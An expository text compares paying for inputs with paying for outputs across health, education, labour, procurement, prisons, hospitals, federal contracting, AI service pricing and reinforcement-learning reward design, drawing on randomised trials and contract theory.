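A provider on output pay could earn more by sending risky patients elsewhere, and a provider on either contract could leave bad cases off the patient list. Either action voided the contract. The researchers measured results themselves by interviewing up to 25 recent mothers per provider, 2,895 in all. They also surveyed about 75 households around each clinic and found no sign that providers had turned patients away or failed to report them. Judging by characteristics such as age and birth history, patients in the two paid groups were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to have a complication than those in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that better care attracted riskier patients, in which case the trial understates the contracts' effect.

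In the comparison group, 36.5% of mothers had a haemorrhage. The input contract lowered the rate by 8.4 percentage points (23%) and the output contract by 7.4 points (20%), a difference well within the range of chance. Providers under either contract were also about 7 points more likely than the comparison group to stock the drugs that reduce bleeding. The other three outcomes did not detectably improve. Providers can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and 99% of those in the comparison group already wore gloves during delivery, a key protection against sepsis.

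How the input contract worked is less clear, because none of the five areas of care it paid for improved measurably. Mohanan and colleagues point out that each area combines many steps, and only a few of them affect bleeding. The contract may also have made providers take the guidelines more seriously in general.

Mothers received less advice about caring for their newborns under the output contract, even though it paid for newborn survival. Before the trial, providers had generally attributed newborn deaths to what families did at home. Providers who believed this had little reason to work for a survival bonus, but the input contract paid them to give the advice whether or not they thought it useful.

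### Did better-trained providers gain more from output pay?

If output pay works by letting agents use specific knowledge, it should help skilled providers most. In the 2019 working paper, providers with advanced training had haemorrhage rates 9 points lower than other providers under the output contract, and no different under the input contract. The output contract also made the better-trained providers 36 points more likely to say they had introduced new ways of delivering care, while the estimate for the input contract was 14 points and not distinguishable from zero.

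These comparisons rest on small groups, since only about 19 providers on output contracts lacked advanced training. Better-trained providers also worked in better-equipped clinics. When the researchers allowed the contracts' effects to vary with the clinic's facilities as well, the estimated advantage was 7.4 points with a standard error of 9.9, so it could easily be zero. In the 2021 published version, Mohanan and colleagues write only that providers with advanced qualifications "may have performed better" under output contracts.

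### Why the payment gap does not settle efficiency

The average provider earned 13,850 rupees (about $250) under the input contract and 56,812 rupees (about $1,030) under the output contract. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, concludes in its summary *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India* that rewarding inputs was more cost-effective. That is true of these two contracts at these prices, but it doesn't show that input pay is more efficient in general.

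The researchers could not know in advance what each improvement would cost the providers, so they set prices using a fixed budget and rough estimates of existing performance. They tested only one set of prices for each contract, and they acknowledge that a much less generous output contract might have achieved the same reduction. But it might also have achieved no reduction. *Performance-based incentives and community health workers' outputs, a systematic review* describes a study in which Indian child-care workers received a payment for each child whose weight improved. Payments of 200 rupees reduced malnutrition, while payments of 100 rupees had no significant effect.

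Much of the money paid for outputs also rewarded results that the contract had not produced. A provider whose patients had no haemorrhages would have earned 29,750 rupees for that outcome, so at least 27,000 rupees of the average payment came from the other three outcomes, which did not improve. Providers earned this money because their patients' rates of these outcomes were already below the thresholds for payment. Lower thresholds would have saved some of it.

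These providers did not negotiate their contracts and could not lose money, so the gap can't measure a risk premium, although Mohanan and colleagues suggest that it may reflect one. As in the linear model, payments do not change the surplus. Efficiency depends on the costs of effort, risk and measurement, and the trial did not estimate any of these costs for an ordinary health programme. A health service would have to pay for some version of the interviews under either contract.

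### Paying pupils for books, grades and test scores

Fryer (2010), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, drew a much stronger conclusion from randomised experiments in four American cities: paying pupils for inputs raises achievement and paying them for outputs does not. Schools in Dallas paid pupils for reading books, and those in Washington, DC, paid for attendance, good behaviour and other inputs. Schools in New York paid for test scores and those in Chicago for course grades. Reading comprehension rose by at least 0.18 standard deviations in Dallas. The estimated gain in reading in Washington was at least 0.15 standard deviations, but only marginally significant.

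The 2011 journal version of *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* leaves out Washington and finds no significant effect on achievement tests in any of the three remaining cities. The effects are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets:

| City and school year | What earned money | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd grade | $2 per book, after a short quiz | 0.012 (0.069) | 0.079 (0.086) |
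| New York, 4th grade | Up to $25 per test | −0.026 (0.034) | 0.062 (0.047) |
| New York, 7th grade | Up to $50 per test | 0.004 (0.017) | −0.031 (0.037) |
| Chicago, 9th grade | Up to $50 per course every five weeks | −0.006 (0.028) | −0.010 (0.023) |

The exception was in Dallas, where pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.173 standard deviations. Scores fell by 0.118 standard deviations among pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, but the fall was not statistically significant. The 2010 estimate for Dallas is close to the later one for the English test alone. Fryer suspects the payments led struggling Spanish speakers to read English books at the expense of their Spanish, but he says only another experiment could confirm this.

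Fryer designed the experiments to detect effects of 0.15 standard deviations or more, so any of them may have missed smaller effects. In the 2011 article, he presents the advantage of paying for inputs as speculation. The comparison is also between cities, so differences in the results could also come from the pupils' ages, the size of the rewards or the tests.

His main explanation is that pupils don't know how to produce better scores, whereas a pupil in Dallas only had to know how to read a book. Researchers who followed twelve New York pupils found them excited about the money. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. But when the researchers asked pupils how they could earn more next time, they talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. Nobody mentioned studying harder,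 doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

This is the reverse of Prendergast's Armenian project, where the agent knows which actions work and the principal doesn't. But twelve pupils are a small sample, and Fryer lists other explanations that fit his results. Pupils may know what to do but lack the self-control to study for a test several weeks away. They may see scores as mostly luck, or they may need good teachers and engaged parents before effort can raise their scores.

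### A direct comparison in Indian classrooms

Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, tested both kinds of pay in the same setting, which removed most of the differences between Fryer's cities. The trial covered 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, where pupils in grades four to six learned mathematics on tablets. Units lasted about six weeks, and every class had the same practice modules and end-of-unit test. Some classes earned points for mastering the modules and others for correct answers on the test. Pupils could exchange the points for items such as erasers and chess sets, worth up to about 200 rupees per unit under either scheme. A few days after the end-of-unit test, all classes took a second test with no rewards, and Hirshleifer used its results to compare them.

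Pupils paid for inputs scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than unpaid pupils. Pupils paid for outputs scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than unpaid pupils, but this difference was not significant in most versions of the analysis. Raising one pupil's score by 0.1 standard deviations cost about $0.32 when pupils were paid for inputs and $0.60 when they were paid for outputs.

Pupils paid for output did not have to work out which activity would help, because their teachers had assigned the modules and the research staff had explained how to learn from them. Not knowing what to do therefore can't explain the whole difference, although pupils may still have underestimated how much extra effort would raise their scores. Timing also seems to matter. Input pay arrived throughout the unit, and its effect was 0.28 standard deviations larger for pupils who had shown a strong preference for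 immediate rewards before the trial, though the other pupils also responded strongly.

The gain was large partly because the test drew its questions from the same pools as the modules pupils were paid to complete. In Houston, where Fryer and Holden paid for objectives that only partly overlapped with the state examination, the gain in mathematics was much smaller. Hirshleifer's input measure was also closer to an output than attendance or hours, because a pupil completed a module only after answering eight of the last ten questions correctly.

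### Teachers who turn up and workers who speed up

Paying for attendance can work well when absence is the main problem. In *Incentives Work* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied 113 single-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, where teachers were often absent. A charity gave cameras to 57 of the schools, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. Teachers in these schools earned 1,000 rupees for attending 20 days in a month, plus 50 rupees for each extra day or minus 50 rupees for each day short of 20, with a minimum of 500 rupees.

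Absence was 21% in the schools with cameras and 42% in the others, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Teachers in the camera schools were as likely as other teachers to be teaching when an inspector arrived unannounced, which suggests they were not just turning up for the photographs. The trial introduced monitoring and pay together, so comparing the schools does not separate their effects. But teachers who had already missed too many days to earn more than the minimum attended less at the end of the month and more once a new month began, which suggests that pay affected attendance.

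The classic evidence for output pay comes from Safelite, the windscreen company that Gibbons uses as an example, where productivity rose 44% after installers moved from hourly wages to piece rates with a guaranteed minimum. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) followed about 3,000 installers through the change. Part of the increase came from the same people working faster, and most of the rest came from the company attracting and keeping more productive workers. A typical worker's pay rose by about 10%, so the company kept much of the gain. It also limited careless work by making installers redo faulty jobs without pay.

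A randomised trial in Uganda also gives evidence for output pay, as Lazear's non-randomised study did. *Degrees of Randomness in Rerandomization Procedures* (2023) summarises the trial, in which Burchardi and colleagues assigned different contracts to 304 tenant farmers. Those who kept 75% of their crop produced 60% more than those who kept 50%.

Safelite's hourly wage paid workers for being present, and the Ugandan trial compared a stronger output incentive with a weaker one, so neither study compares output pay with pay for well-chosen steps. Hirshleifer makes a similar distinction between paying for time and paying for specific input activities. The two studies show that output pay can greatly increase effort when workers know how to do the job, but not that it would work better than a good input contract.

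### Better practice without better health

Input pay can also change what people do without changing the result. The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, did not pay anyone for performance, but it tested the assumption behind input pay that changing what people do will change the result. Coaches spent eight months helping birth attendants in 60 health facilities use a checklist, and another 60 facilities served as a comparison (Katherine Semrau and colleagues, 2017, *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India*).

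After two months of coaching, attendants carried out 73% of the recommended practices that observers checked, compared with 42% in the other facilities. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. The share of births followed by a death or a serious complication for the mother within a week barely differed, at 15.1% with coaching and 15.3% without. The trial included more than 157,000 mothers, so too little data is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear difference. A health service that paid for those practices would have paid for a large improvement in them without a measurable gain in health. The checklist may have left out what mattered most in these facilities, such as skill in handling emergencies.

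In *Effect of Financial Incentives for Process, Outcomes, or Both on Cholesterol Level*, Reese, Barankay and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap when they paid patients. They gave 764 Americans who often skipped their statins a pill bottle that recorded each opening. One group could win a daily lottery prize by opening the bottle, a second earned $126 for each quarter in which their cholesterol fell far enough, and a third could earn both at half the value. A fourth group received neither incentive.

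Patients paid only through the lottery opened the bottle on 83% of days, compared with 70% for patients without incentives. After a year, cholesterol had fallen by about 37 mg/dL without incentives, 40 with pay for pills, 42 with pay for cholesterol and 43 with both. None of the three paid groups had a significantly larger reduction than the unpaid group. Some patients may have moved their pills from an ordinary box to the bottle that earned money, in which case bottle openings increased more than pill-taking did.

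Reviews of pay for doctors and clinics show the same pattern. *From Volume to Value*, a systematic review of payment for preventive care, found more consistent effects on processes such as screening and diabetes monitoring than on patients' health. Many of the studies followed patients for only six to 24 months, so they may have missed health benefits that appeared later.

### What the trials suggest about knowledge, skill and cost

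Output pay works only if the agent knows how to improve the result or can find out. Ugandan farmers and windscreen installers knew their work, while the pupils in New York apparently did not know how to study for a better score. Most adults can name several ways to lose weight, and *Enhancing Weight Loss Programs*, a meta-analysis, found that people lost more weight when programmes paid for weight loss or for several targets than when they paid for behaviours. However, the overall effect of the payments was small, and the kind of target made no difference once the payments stopped.

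Paying for inputs requires the principal to know which actions work, since otherwise the money may go to useless steps. A charity can be confident that pupils learn little from an absent teacher, but even steps chosen by medical experts may not improve health, as with the BetterBirth checklist. If the agent doesn't know what works either, paying for outputs may reward luck.

A principal who is unsure which steps to list may still recognise good work. Brown's *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* reports a randomised trial in 230 Pakistani schools, where pay based on managers' evaluations of teachers raised test scores about as much as pay based on the scores themselves.

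The evidence on skill is weaker. Mohanan and colleagues recommend guideline-based pay where health workers have little training, and their results are consistent with that advice. But the trial was too small to show that highly trained providers do better with output pay. A stronger test would recruit many more providers at each level of training and randomise contracts within each level.

The three direct comparisons differ on which kind of pay cost more. Output pay cost about four times as much as input pay in Karnataka for a similar fall in haemorrhages, and almost twice as much per unit of learning in Mumbai and Pune. In the statin trial, the typical patient received $445 for inputs and $252 for outputs, although a patient who met every target could expect about the same from either scheme. Opening a bottle every day was evidently easier than meeting the cholesterol target every quarter.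 Researchers would need to test several prices for each kind of pay to find out which buys an improvement more cheaply. None of the three trials did this, although Fryer and Holden tested several prices for a single input in Houston.

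## Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts in procurement

A government that wants a bridge can agree a price of $100 million with a builder, or it can agree to repay whatever the builder spends and add a fee. The first arrangement is a fixed-price contract, which pays for an output, the finished bridge. The second is a cost-plus, or cost-reimbursement, contract, which pays for inputs such as steel, fuel and labour. Under a fixed price, the builder is the residual claimant on cost, since each dollar saved adds to its profit and each overrun reduces it, while under cost-plus the buyer is the residual claimant.

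Cost-plus contracts give weaker incentives than the input-based pay in the earlier examples. A doctor paid for logged hours earned money by working those hours, but a cost-plus contractor is only reimbursed for what it spends. It gains nothing from care or planning that doesn't appear in its accounts.

### Who gains from a saving

Suppose the bridge will cost 100 to build as planned. By reorganising the work, the contractor could reduce this to 70, but its managers would have to put in time worth 10, which they cannot bill. The reorganisation is worth 20 overall. The contract decides who would gain from it, and therefore whether it happens:

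| Contract | Contractor's gain | Buyer's gain | Does the contractor reorganise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Cost-plus with a fixed fee | −10 | 30 | No |
| Savings split equally | 5 | 15 | Yes |

If the contractor could bill the 10, it would be indifferent under cost-plus, and an equal split would give each side 10. A fee set as a percentage of cost is worse than a fixed fee, because the contractor's fee shrinks when it saves money. US law prohibits federal agencies from using contracts with percentage-of-cost fees.

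The buyer gains nothing in the first row only because the parties set the price before anyone thought of the saving. If several bidders know about the saving in advance, competition will lower the price by most of the 20.

Under equal sharing, a contractor passes up some worthwhile savings. It will not spend 16 to save 30, because its half of the savings is only 15. But it also bears only half of any overrun. For a risk-averse contractor, the best share follows the linear model's formula, with cost as the noisy measure.

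### A menu for contractors who know their costs

Contractors usually know more than the buyer about how expensive a job will be. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1986) studies a buyer who can audit the final cost but cannot tell whether a low cost came from hard work or an easy job. A single fixed price has to be high enough for a high-cost firm to accept, so a low-cost firm collects an information rent, much like the expert fruit picker. Laffont and Tirole showed that the buyer does better by offering a menu of contracts and letting the firm choose.

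In a simplified example, the firm is equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost. Without effort to economise, the low-cost firm would spend 90 and the high-cost firm 100. Either can reduce its spending by e at a private cost of e²/40. The ideal reduction is 20, which has a private cost of 10, so the project's total cost, including effort, is 80 for the low-cost firm and 90 for the high-cost firm.

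| What the buyer offers | Paid to low-cost firm | Paid to high-cost firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| A fixed price of 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A choice between a fixed price of 85 and 47.5 plus half of costs | 85 | 92.5 | 88.75 |

The high-cost firm would lose money at a fixed price of 85, so it takes the sharing contract and reduces its spending by only 10. The low-cost firm earns 5 from either contract, so a slightly higher fixed price would make it prefer the fixed-price contract. The buyer halves the low-cost firm's rent from 10 to 5 by accepting too little effort from the high-cost firm. This reduction in rent matters more when the firm is more likely to be low-cost. If two thirds of firms were low-cost, the best alternative to offer alongside the fixed price would be pure cost-plus.

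When there are many types of firm, the most efficient type chooses a fixed-price contract, and less efficient types choose contracts that reimburse a larger share of their costs. A study of such firms could therefore find that fixed-price projects cost less even if the contract itself saved very little.

William Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, found that a buyer who offers only two options, one fixed-price and one cost-plus, gets at least three quarters of the gain from the best menu. He assumed that all cost levels within a range are equally likely and that the disutility of effort takes the same form as in the example.

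### When the plans turn out to be wrong

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the buyer knows exactly what she wants built. In practice, a builder may find rock where the drawings show soil, or a hospital may change its mind about where to put the operating theatres. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models this problem, inspired by private construction. The buyer pays for the design, and a more complete design covers more of the problems and changes that might arise.

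A fixed price covers only the work in the design. If the design proves inadequate, the buyer and contractor have to renegotiate when the contractor has no competitors and knows better than the buyer what the change will cost. Under cost-plus, the contractor can make the change and bill the buyer for it. A fixed price gives the contractor a stronger incentive to cut costs but makes changes more expensive.

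Suppose a fixed price saves 20, as in the bridge example, and each renegotiation wastes 50 in delay and argument. For a warehouse, detailed plans costing 3 leave a 10% chance of a change that forces renegotiation, so the fixed price is worth 20 − 3 − 5 = 12 more than cost-plus. For a hospital, the same spending leaves a 50% chance of such a change, so the fixed price is worth 8 less than cost-plus. Better plans would reduce the risk, but planning for everything that could go wrong in a hospital is expensive. The model therefore predicts fixed prices with detailed designs for simple projects, and cost-plus with looser designs for complex ones. An earlier version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, also shows when these two contracts beat other incentive contracts, which helps explain why they are so common.

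Uncertainty favours paying for inputs here, but it favoured paying for output in Prendergast's Armenian project, because the two output measures differ in how much of what the principal wants they cover. Profit reflected most of what the construction company wanted, so its manager could respond to new information without asking anyone. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays for the building in the drawings, which may no longer be the building they want.

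Highway paving contracts show roughly how much changes cost. Contractors bid a price for each unit of work, such as a tonne of asphalt, and the actual quantities often differ from the engineers' estimates. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis used the bids to estimate adaptation costs, which include the costs of disruption and disputes. These averaged about 10% of the winning bid. The published version (Bajari et al., 2014) gives a range of 7.5% to 14%. The losses from bidders' private information and local market power, which most theories of procurement focus on, were much smaller.

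Bidders also responded strategically to gaps in the contracts. For example, a contractor who thinks the engineers have underestimated how much asphalt a job needs can bid a high unit price for asphalt and a low one for something else. The total bid still looks competitive, but the final payment will be larger if the contractor is right.

The estimate measures a cost of the existing contracts. It does not mean that cost-plus would save 10%, because a switch would weaken the incentive to economise. The estimate also depends on the bidding model used to infer adaptation costs.

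Private buyers appear to take such costs into account. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. The analysis suggests that auctions may work poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available. Auctions may also keep the buyer from using the contractor's expertise during design, because the two sides hardly talk before the price is set.

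### Savings that lower quality

A fixed price also rewards savings that the buyer would not want. Suppose that the reorganisation that saves 30 for an effort of 10 also lowers quality by 25, in a way that no contract can specify. The reorganisation now causes a net loss of 5, but the contractor still gains 20 from it under a fixed price. If the contractor keeps only half of the saving, it still gains 5. It would have a reason not to reorganise only if it kept less than a third of the saving.

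*The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) analysed quality shading, in which a contractor cuts costs at the expense of quality, by comparing a private contractor with a public employee who runs the same service. The contractor can make any change to the service that the contract does not forbid, and keeps the savings. The employee needs the government's approval and receives only part of the benefit of a new idea. The contractor therefore works harder both at cutting costs and at improving quality, but has too strong an incentive to cut costs because others bear the loss of quality. The incentive to improve quality is still too weak, because the contractor has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement.

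The result resembles the multitask model's, with cost as the well-measured task, but here the incentives come from who has the right to change the service. The case for public provision is strongest when cost-cutting does serious damage and new ideas for improving quality matter little. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny judged it very strong for police and armed forces and reasonably persuasive for prisons. They favoured private provision for rubbish collection and weapons production.

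### Prisons as a test

A prison contract can specify meals and cell sizes, but it can't easily specify when a guard should use force. Guards are also a large part of a prison's cost. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore worried that private prisons would save money by hiring less well-trained guards, and that violence would increase.

Some later evidence supports them. In 2016, the US Justice Department's inspector general compared 14 federal contract prisons with 14 similar prisons run by the government. The contract prisons had more safety and security incidents per inmate in most categories, and their staff confiscated eight times as many contraband mobile phones. However, the inspectors could not separate the effect of private management from differences in the inmates and locations.

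In *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities* (2005), Patrick Bayer and David Pozen studied young offenders in Florida. For-profit facilities cost the state less than nonprofit ones, but more of the people they released reoffended. The extra cost of locking up reoffenders cancelled the savings, even without counting the harm to victims.

Mississippi's contracts with private prisons had a different problem. The state paid a daily rate for each occupied bed. In *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, Anita Mukherjee (2021) found that inmates in private prisons served 90 days longer than those in public prisons, which offset about half of the savings from contracting. The private prisons recorded more conduct violations, which can delay release, and the extra time had no apparent effect on reoffending. The loss arose because the state paid for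 each day of custody. A fixed price per prisoner for the whole sentence would avoid it but would reward early release.

Public supervision may prevent some of the damage. In the Brazilian state of Paraná, private companies ran several prisons under the on-site supervision of public officials. Sandro Cabral, Sergio Lazzarini and Paulo Furquim de Azevedo (2010) found in *Private Operation with Public Supervision* that this arrangement cost less without lowering measured quality. This is consistent with the theory, because an official who can veto harmful cost cuts restores some of the control that the government gave up. But the study compared only a few prisons, so it cannot show how well such supervision would work elsewhere.

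### Hospitals paid per case

Until October 1983, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, reimbursed hospitals for their reasonable costs, an arrangement close to a cost-plus contract. It then began to pay something close to a fixed price, a set amount for each stay based on which of about 470 diagnosis groups the patient belonged to. A hospital that discharged a patient a day earlier now kept the money it saved.

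Katherine Kahn and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-Based Prospective Payment System*, examined the records of 14,012 patients with one of five conditions, such as heart failure or a hip fracture. Stays were 24% shorter after the payment system was introduced. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but that figure can fall because patients leave sooner and die elsewhere. Deaths within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how sick patients were, fell from 16.5% to 15.4%. Deaths within 180 days hardly changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%.

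As part of the same project, Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues (1990) studied the condition of patients on the day they left. They reported that the share of patients sent home medically unstable, for example with a new fever, rose from 10% before the change to 15% afterwards. Among all patients discharged unstable, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of those discharged stable.

Hospitals thus shortened stays and, to some extent, lowered quality, but without the rise in deaths that critics had feared. Medicine was also improving during these years, which could have hidden some harm in a before-and-after comparison. David Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payment*, partly addressed this problem by comparing hospitals whose average payments changed by different amounts. Where payments fell, some deaths came sooner, but mortality after a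 year was no higher. Professional standards and the threat of lawsuits may have limited the damage, as may hospitals' dependence on referrals from doctors, who notice poor care.

A treated case is closer to an output than a day in a hospital bed is, but it is still an input to health, and hospitals can manipulate how they record it. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Leemore Dafny (2005) studied a 1988 change that raised payments for some diagnoses. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mostly by recording more patients under the better-paid codes. She found little sign that they treated those patients more intensively.

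### US federal contracts in 2025 and 2026

The US government is trying to move its purchases towards fixed prices. In 2025, agencies began using a simplified version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, under temporary departures from the old text. The General Services Administration, which buys for many other agencies, began applying new rules on contract types on 3 November 2025 (Koses, *GSA RFO Deviation Part 16 Supplement 1*).

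An executive order of 30 April 2026, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), went further by making fixed-price contracts "the default and preferred method of procurement". According to the order, cost reimbursement gives contractors little reason to control costs, and the government committed about $120 billion to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. The order also gave each agency 90 days to review its ten largest contracts without fixed prices and try to renegotiate them.

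Guidance from Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, applies the policy to new solicitations from 15 July. An agency head, or a senior political appointee, must approve a written justification for a contract without a fixed price if it is worth at least:

- $100 million at the Department of Defense
- $35 million at NASA
- $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security
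- $10 million at any other agency

Research contracts, emergency work and the development of major systems before production are exempt. Officials may still use cost reimbursement only if they cannot define the work well enough for a fixed price or cannot estimate its cost accurately enough. These exceptions roughly match Bajari and Tadelis's model. An existing rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 16* also roughly matches it. The rule bars cost reimbursement for the production of major weapons, with an exception, and the design has usually settled by the time production starts.

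The guidance also requires approval for one type of fixed-price contract, in which the contractor supplies a set amount of effort on work that can be described only in general terms. Rhodes and colleagues treat it like cost reimbursement because the fixed sum pays for hours and the contractor does not have to deliver a particular result. In contract theory, this is input-based pay, even though the contract is called fixed-price.

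The order's reasoning matches the first two rows of the bridge table and is sound for work that both sides can describe. Consulting is a harder case because an agency can set a fixed price for a report but may be unable to specify good advice, and a consultant who keeps the savings can assign less experienced staff. The order also calls for performance-based terms, but these help only if someone can measure the performance.

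Fixed prices also move risk to contractors, who will want a risk premium. The new text limits clauses that let a fixed price change with economic conditions, the National Law Review reports, so a company that expects steel prices to rise has to allow for that in its bid. Earlier administrations had similar policies with mixed results, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Default to Firm Fixed-Price Contracts* (2026). On 18 September 2026, regulators proposed permanent rules that cover contract types. They invited comments until 19 October but gave no date for the final version, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

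### A tanker at a fixed price

Boeing has paid for the cost overruns on the KC-46, an aerial refuelling tanker it built for the Air Force under a contract that fixed the price of development. Early in the programme, both Boeing and the Air Force expected development to cost more than the contract's $4.9 billion ceiling, but the government was not liable for anything above it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Boeing lost another $565 million on the aircraft in the last quarter of 2025, bringing its total losses to roughly $8 billion, according to Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026). Everstine, in *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge*, puts the overrun at $9.55 billion.

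The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2019 that the fixed-price contract and a clause requiring Boeing to correct deficiencies had protected the government from some cost increases. But the aircraft had serious faults. The Air Force was withholding 20% of the payment for each aircraft until Boeing fixed the faults, and had restricted some refuelling.

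Boeing's losses therefore show who paid for the overruns, but not whether the fixed price made development cheaper. The Air Force also had to wait for working aircraft, a burden not reflected in the price. GAO's *Air Force Needs More Focused Metrics and a Risk-Based Mitigation Plan* (2026) reports that the tanker fleet, which also includes the much older KC-135, missed availability standards every year from 2019 to 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Tanker Fleet Struggling with Readiness* attributes this largely to parts shortages and delays in fielding the KC-46. Neither audit compared the programme with a similar one under cost-plus.

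The losses have also made Boeing less willing to sign fixed-price development contracts. Its finance chief told investors that the company had signed none and did not intend to, Cheddar reported. A buyer who insists on a fixed price for uncertain work may therefore attract fewer bidders and pay higher prices on later contracts, a cost that does not appear in the original contract's accounts.

### AI services sold by the token or by the task

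Companies that buy AI services face the same choice. Many providers charge by the token, a unit of text, often a word or part of one. The bill usually includes tokens that the model generates while working on a problem, which the buyer may not be able to see. Other providers charge for each completed task. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 for each customer question it resolved.

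A price per token resembles a time-and-materials contract, under which a builder charges a set rate per hour. The buyer bears the risk that the job takes more hours or tokens than expected. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, its computing costs are $4 per million, and a customer's question takes 50,000 tokens. The provider then earns 30 cents after computing costs. If it learns to answer the question in 20,000 tokens, it earns only 12 cents. If it instead charged 99 cents per resolved question, the same improvement would raise its earnings from 79 to 91 cents.

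Competition weakens providers' incentive to waste tokens, because buyers can compare the cost of finishing similar jobs and switch providers. Buyers can make that comparison only if they can tell which jobs were finished properly.

Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* that under per-token pricing a provider can also secretly run a cheaper model and keep the difference, since the buyer sees only the text. Under true cost-plus, the provider would gain nothing by doing so. They propose paying according to an automated assessment of the text's quality, with contracts that still work when the buyer does not know the provider's costs.

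Even the token count is hard for users to verify. Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, note that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, so a provider can report more tokens than the model produced and the user can't prove it. They suggest charging by the character, which the user can count. This would remove the provider's reason to misreport how the text was divided, but it wouldn't measure the quality of the text.

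Payment per resolved task gives the provider a reason to save computing power and to get the answer right, to the extent that the measure of success detects wrong answers. Intercom counts a question as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Some of the customers who leave will have given up. A company can estimate how many by reading a sample of the conversations, and adjust the price or the definition. Sampling is less useful for a legal opinion or a long piece of research, because the buyer may not recognise a mistake even after reading the whole text. With a price per task, the buyer then pays for delivery whether or not the work is correct, and the provider can save money by checking its work less.

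## Outcome rewards and shaped rewards set beside the two kinds of pay

Training rewards share much of the structure of contracts with companies that sell AI services by the token or by the task. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) defines a contract as a list of non-negative payments, one for each possible outcome, which the principal sets before the agent acts. An outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same form. However, a company earns money and can turn down a contract that pays too little, while a training reward is only a number that the policy cannot turn down.

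In the table below, a close match means that results about contracts usually apply to rewards too. A partial match lacks some feature that contract theory relies on.

| In a contract | In reinforcement learning | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The designer who chooses the reward | Close | Both commit first and have to anticipate the response |
| Agent | The policy | Partial | Pay changes what a worker chooses, while training changes the policy itself |
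| Pay | The reward | Partial | The designer gives up nothing when the reward is high |
| Effort | Computation, such as the number of tokens generated | Partial | It costs the policy nothing unless the designer adds a penalty |
| Measure | The test, checker or judging model that sets the reward | Close | Either can differ from what the principal values |
| Noise | Luck in sampling, in the environment and in grading | Partial | It can slow learning, but no one has to pay a risk premium |
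| Monitoring cost | The people and computing power that grading requires | Close | It limits how much the principal can check |
| Specific knowledge | What the policy finds out by trial | Partial | A worker usually has it before the work starts |
| Right to refuse | None | Missing | There is no participation constraint |

The economic idea of effort can fit an AI model better once the model is in use. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a contract model by Sreenivas and Larson in which an AI agent chooses both a technology and an effort level, such as a token budget.

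*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets a stricter standard for such comparisons. Two models match exactly only if translating one into the other preserves the value of every strategy, and therefore the set of solutions. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that once the principal has fixed her payments, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The agent's side of the problem can therefore meet the standard. The differences come mostly from the principal's side, where rewards are free in machine learning, and from how a policy is learned.

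### A bonus that works like an advance

A robot that earns a reward only for delivering a parcel may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Designers often add bonuses for progress, but these can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one type of bonus avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. Each move from s to a next state s′ then earns an extra reward:

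bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

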